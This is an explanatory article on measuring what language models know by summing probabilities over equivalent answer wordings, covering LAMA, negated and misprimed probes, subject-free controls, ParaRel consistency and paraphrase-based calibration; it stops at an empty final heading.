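# Testing what a language model knows by the probability it gives to classes of answers

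## What it means to measure a model's knowledge by probability

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. A chatbot uses such a program to repeatedly pick a likely continuation and add it to the text. The program learned its estimates from an enormous quantity of human writing and picked up many facts in the process. Researchers can investigate which facts it learned by asking questions and reading the replies, but each reply is only one sample from the many the model could have produced. The probabilities of the possible answers carry more information. They show whether a right answer was close to certain or barely more likely than a wrong one, and whether a model that answered wrongly gave the right answer almost as much probability.

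A language model assigns probabilities to exact strings of text, but the same fact can be worded in more than one way. "NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer, yet each has its own probability. Since 2019, researchers have developed a family of tests piecemeal to deal with this problem, and it still has no settled name. The tester first gathers the wordings that mean the same thing and adds up their probabilities (or, in some tests, takes the highest). The tester then compares the result with another figure, such as the probability of a plausible wrong answer, or the probability of the same answer without the question.

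### Tokens, prompts and the probability of an answer

Models work with tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. Most current models get their list from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters and merges pairs into bigger and bigger pieces according to a list of rules (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). A common word may be a single token, while a longer one is often split into two or three. For example, a tokeniser (the program that splits the text) might split "probability" into "prob" and "ability" (Pimentel and Meister, 2024, *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*).

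The text that the tester hands to the model is the prompt. For any prompt, the model puts out a probability for every token that could come next, plus one for the event that the text ends there, and all these numbers sum to 1. The probability of a whole answer then follows from the chain rule of probability theory: take the probability of the first token given the question, multiply by the probability of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on to the end. For an answer y with n tokens to a question q:

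P(y|q) = P(y₁|q) × P(y₂|q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(end|q, y)

In an invented example, a model is asked "What is the most populous city in the United States?" It gives "New" a probability of 0.75, "York" 0.8 after "New", "City" 0.4 after "New York", and stopping there 0.75. The probability of the complete answer "New York City" is the product of these, 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.18.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum of the logs of its factors, here about −1.71 in natural logs. Since no factor is above 1, an additional token can never raise the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted in *Surface Form Competition* that this average was already standard for scoring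 multiple-choice questions.

A model can produce the same text through more than one sequence of tokens. It could in principle spell "York" letter by letter, for example. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of token sequences for the short string "Hello, world". The usual way of scoring a string counts only the canonical sequence, which is the one the tokeniser itself would produce, so it underestimates the probability of the text. The error is typically small, and in the "Hello, world" example the canonical sequence is the most probable, so most testers accept it.

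### Why one string is a poor measure

Much bigger losses happen between different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this problem surface form competition, where a surface form is the exact wording of an answer, as distinct from its meaning. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability the model gives to "United States" is unavailable to "USA". In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has to name the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one, so the test result depends on which spelling of the correct answer the tester picks.

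The multiple-choice format makes this worse because the options include only one wording of the right answer, and sometimes an odd one. In another of their examples, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that understands the question may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath", so scoring by single strings favours answers that have few paraphrases.

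A model also gives higher probability to answers that are common or easy to write, whatever the question. "Canada" gets a higher probability than "U.S. of A." partly because people write "Canada" so often. "I don't know" often gets a high probability too, because it fits almost anywhere.

The same paper's figures for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, show how far this can go. The smallest GPT-3 model in the experiment, with 2.7 billion parameters, got 58.5% right with the question in front of it and 62.2% without it. The second figure does not measure knowledge. Without the question all the items look alike, so the same word always gets the higher probability, and that word is correct for 62.2% of the items. (Two of the four model sizes favoured the other word and scored the remaining 37.8%.) Even the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, reached only 62.5% with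 the question. These accuracies come from models that are now several generations old, but wordings compete in any model, however much it is trained, because probabilities sum to 1.

### The class of answers that mean the same

The remedy is to give the score to the meaning. For a question q, let the equivalence class A be the set of all complete answer strings that mean the same in reply to q. Its probability is the sum over its members:

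P(A|q) = sum of P(a|q) for every string a in A

We can add the probabilities of different strings because the model produces exactly one complete string at a time. If it produces "NYC", it has not produced "New York City", so the two events are disjoint. For this reason, Pimentel and Meister define the probability of any set of strings as the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it.

The words "in reply to q" matter because two phrases can be equivalent answers to one question but not to another. "New York" and "New York City" belong together as answers to the question about the most populous city. If the question is which state Buffalo is in, "New York" is right and "New York City" is wrong. A tester therefore cannot use one list of synonyms for every question.

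Tests that don't measure probability can also use a set of acceptable answers. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts a model as having mastered a fact if its output falls in such a set, for example one containing "Biden" and "Joe Biden" for the question of who was US president in 2024. This set is also an equivalence class, but the criterion gives a yes or no for a single output, whereas P(A|q) is the share of outputs that would fall in the set if sampling continued indefinitely.

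Nobody can list every wording in the class of correct answers, which includes not only "New York City" and "NYC" but also "It's New York" and "New York City, of course". Summing over a finite list of correct wordings therefore gives a lower bound on P(A|q). The bound's tightness depends on how the model tends to phrase its answers, and a prompt that induces short answers makes it much tighter.

### Why every string needs an end

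The last factor in the chain rule, the probability of stopping, is easy to forget. Holtzman and colleagues leave it out of their formula, which is a product over the tokens of the answer alone. That product is the prefix probability, the chance that the model's output begins with this string, whatever comes afterwards. Leaving out the stopping probability may do little harm when comparing two fixed options (some of their options end in a full stop, which partly serves as an end mark), but it makes a sum over a class of answers invalid.

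With the invented figures above, outputs that begin with "New York" have a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, and those that begin with "New York City" have a probability of 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24. Every output that begins with "New York City" also begins with "New York", so the 0.60 already includes the 0.24. If "NYC" has a prefix probability of 0.05, adding all three gives 0.89, which counts the 0.24 twice. If "York" were certain to follow "New", the total would be 0.75 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.10, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

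The end mark removes the overlap. Suppose the model stops after "New York" half the time. Then the complete answer "New York" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. "New York City" still has 0.18, and "NYC" has 0.04 if the model stops after it four times in five. These three answers are now mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added, which gives a P(A|q) of 0.52 on this list. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) describes the end factor as the probability that a model generating a string "will only generate" it "and not continue it". *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) obtains the same factor by dividing the probability of the complete string by the probability of the prefix, here 0.30 / 0.60.

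Pimentel and Meister mention another option, which is to drop any string that begins with another string in the set, because the shorter string's prefix probability already includes the longer one's. This is correct for their purpose, computing the probability of words. It is risky for answers, because the prefix probability of "New York" also includes the probability of "New York is second to Los Angeles", which does not belong in the class.

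The tokenisers of the GPT models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the token "York" may be a whole word or the start of "Yorkshire". The probability of the word "York" must therefore include the chance that a new word starts next. Pimentel and Meister found that many recent linguistics studies had left this out. When they redid two earlier analyses with the correction, the conclusions held, but the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts.

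The tester partly decides what counts as the end of an answer. A chat-tuned model, which has been trained further to answer as an assistant, emits a special token when its turn is over. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to keep writing, so the tester needs a prompt format in which, for example, a line break ends the answer.

### What to compare it with

Is 0.52 a lot? Taken alone the number is hard to read. A model might give 0.52 to a famous city on the strength of its fame, and 0.02 to an obscure village that it could only have named if it had learned the fact. So the tester picks a control class C, the strings or prompts whose probability serves as the yardstick, and computes

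score = log P(A|q) − log P(C|q)

which is the log of the ratio between the two. Zero means that the model gives both the same probability, and a positive score means that the correct class is ahead. Suppose C holds "Los Angeles" at 0.12 and "LA" at 0.01. The correct class is ahead by 0.52 to 0.13, or four to one, and the score is log 4, about 1.39. A tester who had compared only the strings "NYC" and "Los Angeles" would have found the wrong answer ahead by three to one.

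Here the control consists of false answers to the same question. Because the prompt stays fixed, anything in it that raises the probability of American cities in general raises it for both classes, so a positive score rules out that the model has merely worked out what type of answer the question calls for. How much more the score rules out depends on the false answers. If the only false answer is "Reykjavik", a positive score shows almost nothing. It means more when the tester picks falsehoods that the model is likely to find tempting, which makes C an adversarial control class. The false answers need all their wordings, just as the true one does, or the correct class wins simply by having more strings in it. It also matters whether C pools five wrong cities into one class or takes each in turn, since a model may give the right answer more probability than any single rival but less than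 the rivals combined.

A true answer may be more probable than the false ones only because its name is more common. To correct for this, the tester subtracts the log-probability of the same answer, A, after a neutral prompt that leaves out the question. The result is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of question and answer, which is the log of how many times more probable the answer is with the question than without it. Holtzman and colleagues found that a language model's estimates for an answer with no context at all "vary wildly", so they used a short lead-in from the same kind of task, such as "because" for questions about causes, and called the result domain conditional PMI. With the largest GPT-3, using this score instead of plain string probability raised accuracy on the OpenBookQA questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy half of ARC, a set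 of school science questions.

PMI can also mislead, because any question about American cities makes any American city more likely. Suppose that after "The answer is:" alone, the New York class has a probability of 0.002 and the Los Angeles class 0.001, and that adding the question multiplies the first by 260 and the second by 130. Both answers then look well supported. Subtracting the Los Angeles PMI from the New York PMI leaves log 2, or about 0.69, so half of the earlier score of 1.39 came from New York being the more common name.

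A tester can also keep the answer and change the subject or the relation in the question. To change the subject, the tester can ask for the most populous city in Canada and measure the probability of the New York class again. If it is 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the original question, the subject has hardly any effect, and the model apparently gives New York a high probability whenever a question asks for a big city. Changing the relation detects a different shortcut. If a model has only linked "United States" with "New York", regardless of the relation, it will also give New York a high probability when asked for the capital of the United States. In both tests, the tester needs to check that the original answer is false for the new question. For example, New York City is also the most populous city in the state of New York, so a drop in probability for that question would count against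 the model.

When we compare the probability of the same answer after two different prompts, a missing wording causes less error because it is missing from both probabilities. The error does not cancel exactly, because a model may phrase its answers differently after different prompts.

### What "know" can mean

Whether a model that does well against all these controls knows the fact depends on what knowledge requires, which philosophers have never agreed on. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) turns five well-known accounts of knowledge from epistemology into conditions on a language model. Under the paper's definitions, a model believes a proposition p if it assigns p high confidence. A stronger notion, "belief+", also requires the model to believe everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts p.

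| Account of knowledge | Philosopher | The model knows p if … | What a probability test can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Sartwell | p is true and the model believes+ it | The belief in p, and a sample of what follows from it |
| Justified true belief | Nozick | p is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | The belief |
| Knowledge as basic, beyond analysis | Williamson | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Nothing, unless all output counts as knowledge |
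| Intellectual virtue | Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | The belief, and some signs of guessing |
| Predictive accuracy | Austin | the model probably has true belief+ in p and in the relevant propositions that follow | The belief in p and in the relevant consequences |

According to a footnote in the paper, high confidence in p cannot just mean a high output probability for the sentence that states p, since most models could give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. It has to mean confidence in p relative to the other values that p could take. The log-ratio score measures nearly the same thing when the control class consists of false answers, for example, by comparing the probability of "New York City is the most populous" with that of "Los Angeles is the most populous". The score therefore bears on belief in this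 sense, assuming that output probabilities express a model's confidence at all, which some philosophers contest.

Testing for belief+ requires much more than one score. A model that believes+ New York City is the most populous American city must also believe that Chicago has fewer people, and such consequences are endless, so nobody can test them all. Austin's version is easier to test because it requires only probable success on the relevant consequences. A decent sample of related questions, each with its own classes and controls, would therefore be fair evidence. Fierro and colleagues observe that most tests of models' knowledge rely loosely on one of these two accounts but don't test the consequences. Typically, researchers credit a model with knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly.

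They also give an example of an inconsistency that adding up probabilities over an equivalence class of answers would not fix, because it comes from the wording of the question. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. To attribute belief in any robust sense, a tester has to vary the wording of both the question and the answer.

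Justification and virtue concern how the model reached its answer, and output probabilities provide little information about that. Fierro and colleagues do mention one proposal to count the probability itself as the justification, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. For virtue, they cite Biran and colleagues, who discard any fact that a model can still predict after they remove critical parts of the input, reasoning that the model must then be guessing. This test is similar to the controls that remove or swap the question. It can detect a guess, but passing it does not establish that a model was aiming at the truth.

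The philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, which she treats as a potential causal structure that explains what a model does. Finding such a structure requires looking inside the model, because two models could produce the same output probabilities in different ways.

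## Fill-in-the-blank tests and the controls that exposed guessing

Most of the problems with strings disappear if every answer is a single token in a fixed position. LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the test that started this line of research, works this way. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, and much of the later research was about how many of the models' correct answers were guesses.

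### LAMA

LAMA treats each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, born-in, Florence). Its main part, T-REx, has 34,039 facts in 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. For each of these relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then made cloze tests by filling in the subject and leaving the object blank. Smaller parts cover births and deaths, common sense ("Ravens can ...") and 305 reworded quiz questions.

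BERT, which Google released in 2018, did best. It is a masked language model, which uses the words on both sides of a blank to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. The blank holds exactly one token, so the candidates are mutually exclusive and the tester needs no stopping probability. Petroni and colleagues ranked about 21,000 tokens that all the models in their comparison shared. A model scores 1 for a fact if the correct object ranks first and 0 otherwise, and the average over facts is called precision at 1, or P@1.

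This simplicity limits which answers can count as correct. "France" can be an answer but "United Kingdom" can't, because it takes two tokens. LAMA also accepts only one wording, so when BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", it didn't match the listed answer, "dog". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that several different answers can be true, since birds have both legs and eyes, and that ranking against one correct word tends to leave out the others.

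BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3% on T-REx, and the smaller BERT-base reached 31.1%. A conventional program that extracted facts from the Wikipedia sentences stating them got 33.8%, with generous help in matching names. BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5%) and worst on relations where a subject can have several objects (24.3%). The correct object was among BERT-large's top ten answers in about 60% of cases.

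Petroni and colleagues also calculated that a model would score 22.0% if it ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation. A model could therefore get about two thirds of BERT-large's score without knowing anything about the subjects. The researchers warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences, but they still defined knowing a fact as filling the blank correctly.

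### Better prompts and the lower bound

A hand-written prompt can fail even when the model has learned the fact. Petroni and colleagues noticed that some of their templates worked worse than alternatives, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They reasoned that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the test prompt. If the training text contained "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", then "Barack Obama was born in" may be a poor prompt for retrieving the fact.

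They collected new prompts by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keeping the words that connect them. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then tried the prompts on separate Wikidata facts, none of them in the test, to find which worked best. The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%.

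Some of the gains came from small changes in wording. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about sports positions added 23.2 percentage points for that relation. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion".

Jiang and colleagues also combined prompts. For a subject x, a candidate answer y and prompts t₁ to tₖ, the combined score is a weighted average of log-probabilities:

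s(y) = w₁ log P(y|x, t₁) + … + wₖ log P(y|x, tₖ)

The weights sum to 1 and come from the separate set of facts. Each prompt is a separate run of the model, so it makes sense to average over prompts but not to add their probabilities. Using log probabilities penalises any answer that even one heavily weighted prompt makes very unlikely. The best combination brought BERT-base to 39.6% and BERT-large to 43.9%.

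BERT-base reaches 52.6% if a fact counts as known whenever at least one of the prompts produces the correct answer. That figure is hard to interpret, because a model that guesses differently with each wording gets dozens of tries at each fact.

The same worry applies, less severely, to the lower-bound argument as a whole, which assumes that every correct answer comes from a stored fact. Lucky guesses and prompts that carry information about the answer both raise the score. With enough of either, the score can exceed what the model knows, so it is no longer a lower bound.

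### Negation and misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested BERT and two other models on altered versions of LAMA's questions. In the negated version, they added "not" to each template. A correct answer to "The theory of relativity was developed by" is wrong for "The theory of relativity was not developed by", so a model's top answers to the two should differ.

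Models often gave the same top answer to a fill-in-the-blank statement and its negation. On the 20,006 T-REx facts from relations with one correct object per subject, BERT-large did so 45.0% of the time, and ELMo 5.5B, an older model, did so 89.4% of the time. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 after "Birds can" and 0.74 after "Birds cannot".

Kassner and Schütze also compared how the models ranked all the candidates for a question and its negation, and found the rankings very similar. To check whether any two questions from the same template would give similar rankings, they compared pairs such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". Changing the person altered BERT-large's ranking more than adding "not" did, except in two groups of relations.

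BERT's failure on this test means that the 0.61 for "fly" can't be read as its confidence that birds can fly. The failure doesn't prove that BERT lacks the positive fact, because negated sentences are rarer in ordinary text, as Kassner and Schütze note, and almost any city is a correct answer to where somebody was not born.

The other alteration is based on "priming", a technique from psychology in which researchers show people one word to influence their response to the next. Kassner and Schütze took only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front of each. Precision therefore starts at 100%, and the table gives the loss in percentage points.

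| What comes before "Munich is located in ..." | Loss on 7,034 facts with one correct object per subject | Loss on 386 birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The right answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same wrong answer, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 | 98.4 |

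The highly ranked wrong answers are the kind of falsehood that makes up an adversarial control class, but here they appear in the prompt. Each also had to be at least 30% less probable than the correct answer, so the test excluded the wrong answers closest in probability to the correct one. Even so, BERT-large no longer gave the correct answer for nearly all the birthplaces it had previously gotten right.

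In one of Kassner and Schütze's examples, BERT-large originally gave Moscow a probability of about 0.30 and Kiev about 0.20 as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. P@1 counts this as a success like any other, although a model might produce the same result from the man's Russian-sounding name alone. With "Kiev?" placed before the prompt, the probability of Kiev rose to almost 1 and that of Moscow fell to about 0.002.

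A model that answers wrongly after mispriming may still have stored the right answer. Words that have just appeared in a text tend to appear again, so repeating them is often a good prediction, and this tendency could override a stored fact. Mispriming measures how easily a preceding word changes the model's answer, which is related to whether the model knows the answer but not the same. Some answers did not change. For example, BERT-large still called the Quran a "religious" text after "Secular?".

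### Names that give the answer away

A model can often guess the right answer from a name. The London Jazz Festival is in London, and a person called Kye Ji-Su is probably a citizen of South Korea. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that BERT sometimes relied on such clues in LAMA. They made a harder subset, LAMA-UHN, by deleting the questions whose answers are easy to guess from names.

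Jiang and colleagues report that removing these questions cut the average T-REx relation from 830 facts to 661, a loss of about a fifth. Accuracy then dropped "dramatically", they write, though their combined prompts still beat the hand-written ones by a wide margin. The deletion can also remove facts the model knows, since it may well have read where the London Jazz Festival takes place. A correct answer on LAMA-UHN is better evidence of knowledge than one on LAMA, but deleting a question doesn't show whether the model knew the fact or guessed it.

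### Prompts without a subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) removed the subject from the prompt in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They gave BERT-large "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", where [MASK] is a blank, and recorded the probabilities for the second blank. Because the prompt names nobody, the probabilities can only reflect what the rest of it suggests. The researchers then compared these probabilities with BERT-large's answers to prompts that named the subject. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

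WIKI-UNI, a set of facts built for comparison with LAMA, covers the same 41 relations, but every possible answer to a relation appears equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in LAMA and 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's predictions stayed almost as concentrated. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, and its P@1 fell from 30.36% to 16.47%.

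Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly does "guided guessing", drawing on answers that the prompt favours, with a moderate influence from the subject. But their figures are also consistent with BERT having some knowledge. Always giving the same answer would score about 22% on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT-large beat this strategy by more on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. P@1 may also have dropped partly because the answers in WIKI-UNI are less famous on average, and so harder to learn.

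The experiment suggests that some prompts may score higher partly because, even without a subject, they produce a mix of answers closer to LAMA's true one. Cao and colleagues compared the subject-free predictions with the true mix using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The hand-written prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36%, Jiang and colleagues' mined prompts 10.40 and 39.49%, and a set of automatically searched prompts 10.27 and 40.36%.

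For example, the mined prompt for where a person worked, "x was born in y", scored 40.25%, against 11.01% for "x used to work in y". People often work where they were born, so the mined prompt can score well without testing whether the model knows where they worked.

Jiang and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and they also reported an average that gives each distinct answer equal weight, because the answer to more than half of LAMA's questions about native language is French. Always picking the most common answer scores 2.2% on this measure. BERT-base scored 22.8% with hand-written prompts and 26.6% with the best combination of prompts. The gain was 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on the usual measure, so some of the improvement from better prompts was real, but probably less than half.

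The subject-free prompt provides a baseline, as the neutral prompt does in pointwise mutual information. Cao and colleagues used it to diagnose whole relations, but it can also be used for a single fact. KaRR, a later test, computes its score from probability ratios of this kind.

### Prompts tuned on an untrained model

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Instead of choosing words, a tester can adjust those numbers directly until the model gives the right answers to a set of training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) did this in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* with a method called OptiPrompt, which predicted an additional 6.4% of the facts in LAMA.

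They then questioned their own result, since a prompt tuned on thousands of facts could learn from them, for instance, that the answer to a question about native language is usually French. Keeping the test facts separate from the training facts doesn't prevent this, because both sets have similar mixes of answers.

A model with random weights makes a good control because it hasn't been trained on any text and so can't have stored any facts. Anything a tuned prompt gets right with it must come from the tuning. Zhong and colleagues ran controls to separate "learning" from "learning to recall". *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual tests, cites their work for the finding that optimised prompts can retrieve facts even from randomly initialised models. The lower-bound argument therefore fails for such prompts unless the tester subtracts what the tuning contributed. Hand-written prompts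 carry much less of this risk, though the people who write them may also pick the wording that scores best.

### Control facts

All these tests share a difficulty, which is that nobody knows exactly what BERT read and remembered. Heinzerling and Inui (2020) got around it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* by putting the facts in themselves. They trained RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on a large set of statements and then tested in what form it had stored them. They distinguished three possibilities:

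- **Rote memory.** The model has stored the sentence word for word, and any change to the question defeats it.
- **Association.** The model has linked the subject with the object and ignores the relation.
- **Fact memory.** The model has stored the fact in a form that different questions can reach.

To distinguish fact memory from association, Heinzerling and Inui paired each fact with a control fact that had the same subject but a different relation and object. For example, the fact that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm has the control that he died in Princeton. A model that has only associated Einstein with both towns would have to guess between them, and would be right about half the time. RoBERTa was trained on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 controls of the form "S died in O". It learned to complete 98% of them correctly, so it must have used the relation.

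The remaining explanation was rote memory, which they tested by rewording the questions. The model chose among Wikidata entities rather than strings, so different wordings of the same answer could not compete with each other. Accuracy fell to 95% with an added ellipsis and by 8 points with an exclamation mark. It was 35% for "S, who is from O", 32% for a direct question, and only 20% for "S is from O". For the least similar wordings, including one that mentioned the person's death as a distraction, it was between 3% and 13%.

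The model had stored the facts but could recall them under only some of the new wordings. A little extra training helped. Between 5 and 50 examples of a new wording were enough when it resembled the original, and up to 500 brought the harder ones to 90%. A copy of the network with no earlier training on ordinary text did much worse, and on the least similar wordings it stayed at 1% to 4% even after 500 examples. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that general training on text is what enables a model to handle paraphrases. The results also support part of Jiang and colleagues' case, because the facts were certainly in the model and it still failed to produce them when the prompt was poor.

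### Agreement across paraphrased prompts

One prompt can miss a stored fact and another can produce a lucky guess, so it makes sense to ask in several ways and check whether the answers agree. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel for this purpose, with 328 templates for 38 relations. A tester can ask where someone was born with "[X] was born in [Y]" and again with "[X] is originally from [Y]". A model is consistent to the extent that its answer stays the same. The measure covers only relations with one correct object per subject, because otherwise two different answers could both be right.

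Consistency was generally low. RoBERTa and ALBERT, which beat BERT on other tasks, were less consistent than BERT. Elazar and colleagues improved consistency by continuing training with an added penalty for inconsistency, which also made the models better at producing correct facts. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended ParaRel to 45 languages. The two multilingual models in that study were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in the other languages.

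Low consistency suggests that a model is guessing, but a model can also guess consistently. One that answers "French" to every question about native language, however worded, is perfectly consistent. Comparing answers across prompts therefore helps catch random guesses but not a guess the model makes every time. The subject-free prompts and the name filter can detect that kind of guess.

### Telling recall from guesswork

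Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) combined these checks in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* Their method, PRISM, builds a separate collection of examples for each model and uses three questions to sort them into four kinds.

Saynova and colleagues first check whether the model is completing a fact at all. If it continues a sentence about a birthplace with "the" or "a", it isn't. They classify ordinary Wikipedia sentences without a factual answer as **generic language modelling**. Next they check whether the model gives the same answer across ParaRel's paraphrases. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as **guesswork** if it appears for only one.

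Finally, they check whether a confident answer could come from a shortcut. They filter for overlap between the subject and the answer, names that suggest a nationality, and answers that the prompt makes likely whoever the subject is. To collect clear cases of **heuristics recall**, they use invented people, about whom the model can't have learned anything. For **exact fact recall**, an answer has to be confident, correct and free of all three shortcuts, and the subject's Wikipedia page must have enough views that the model has probably memorised the fact.

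Few facts meet all these conditions. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the exact-recall collection covers 191 different facts. For Llama 2, from 2023, it covers 580 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 601 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Saynova and colleagues deliberately set strict thresholds and covered only seven relations, so these counts are not estimates of how much the models know.

They also examined CounterFact, a set of facts that other researchers had used to find where GPT-2 XL stores its knowledge. Those researchers had kept the 1,209 facts that the model completed correctly and treated them all as recalled. The model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

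Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing to see whether the distinction corresponds to anything inside the models. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For exact recall, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Guesswork and generic text depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single location was decisive for heuristics. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of factual completion in equal parts, the pattern looked like exact recall, although only a third of the examples were exact recall.

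In a related experiment, the researchers kept the subject in the prompt but blocked information from flowing from its tokens to the position where the model predicts the answer, which is close to removing the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It made little difference for heuristics.

Some of these internal differences may partly reflect how familiar a name is, since the subjects in the exact-recall collection are well known and those in the heuristics collection don't exist. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some doubtful cases through, and that their results differ between high-probability and low-probability answers within a collection. Still, a small classifier given only the causal-tracing results picked the right one of the four kinds 72% to 78% of the time, compared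 with 25% by chance.

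## Adding up the probability of different wordings

ParaRel checks whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded questions. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues varied the wording of the answers instead. They found that question-answering models mostly weren't calibrated. One possible reason was that a test may offer the right answer in a wording that the model gives little probability.

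### Summing over paraphrases

In one question, Addison has practised for months before a driving test, and the model has to describe Addison as excited, careless or devoted. The model gave the right option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. It gave "dedicated" 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11, none of which was an option. The four figures add up to 1.48, so they can't all belong to a single probability distribution, and their total isn't the probability of the equivalence class. But they do show how much the probability can change with the choice of word.

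To find other wordings, Jiang and colleagues translated each option into German and back. Ten translations in each direction gave up to 100 paraphrases, many of them duplicates, and they kept the five most frequent distinct ones. They then added up the probabilities of an option's paraphrases and divided by the total for all the options. For a question X and an option Y:

P(Y|X) = sum of P(Q|X) for every paraphrase Q of Y

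confidence in Y = P(Y|X) / sum of P(Y′|X) for every option Y′

If the probabilities of the paraphrases for three options add up to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15, the confidence in the first option is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. It would also be 60% if all three sums were a hundred times smaller. Dividing by the total makes the options comparable but doesn't show how much probability the model gave to all of them together.

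Back-translation only roughly approximates an equivalence class. For example, "dedication" is close in meaning to "devoted", but it is an odd answer to "How would you describe Addison?"

Jiang and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into bins by the model's confidence and took the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 with further training on question answering. They trained it again to separate right options from wrong ones.

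Summing over paraphrases lowered the error from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder test. It made no difference for questions whose answer is a phrase from a given passage. Accuracy hardly changed, from 76.9% to 76.7% on the first group and from 43.1% to 42.9% on the harder test. With a larger version of the model, the paraphrases helped only on the harder test.

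A simpler correction reduced the error more than summing over paraphrases did. It divides all the log-probabilities by one constant, fitted on other questions, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. This brought the error on the harder test down to 0.075 without any paraphrases. Summing over paraphrases improved calibration modestly and did not help the model choose the right option.

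Researchers still add up wordings, often for simpler classes. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds up the probabilities of four forms of each word, with and without a capital letter and a leading space, but it counts only the first token of each form. KaRR sums over the aliases in a knowledge base. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups phrases with the same meaning and notes that even these totals may change with the wording of the prompt.

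### A score that needs no list of synonyms

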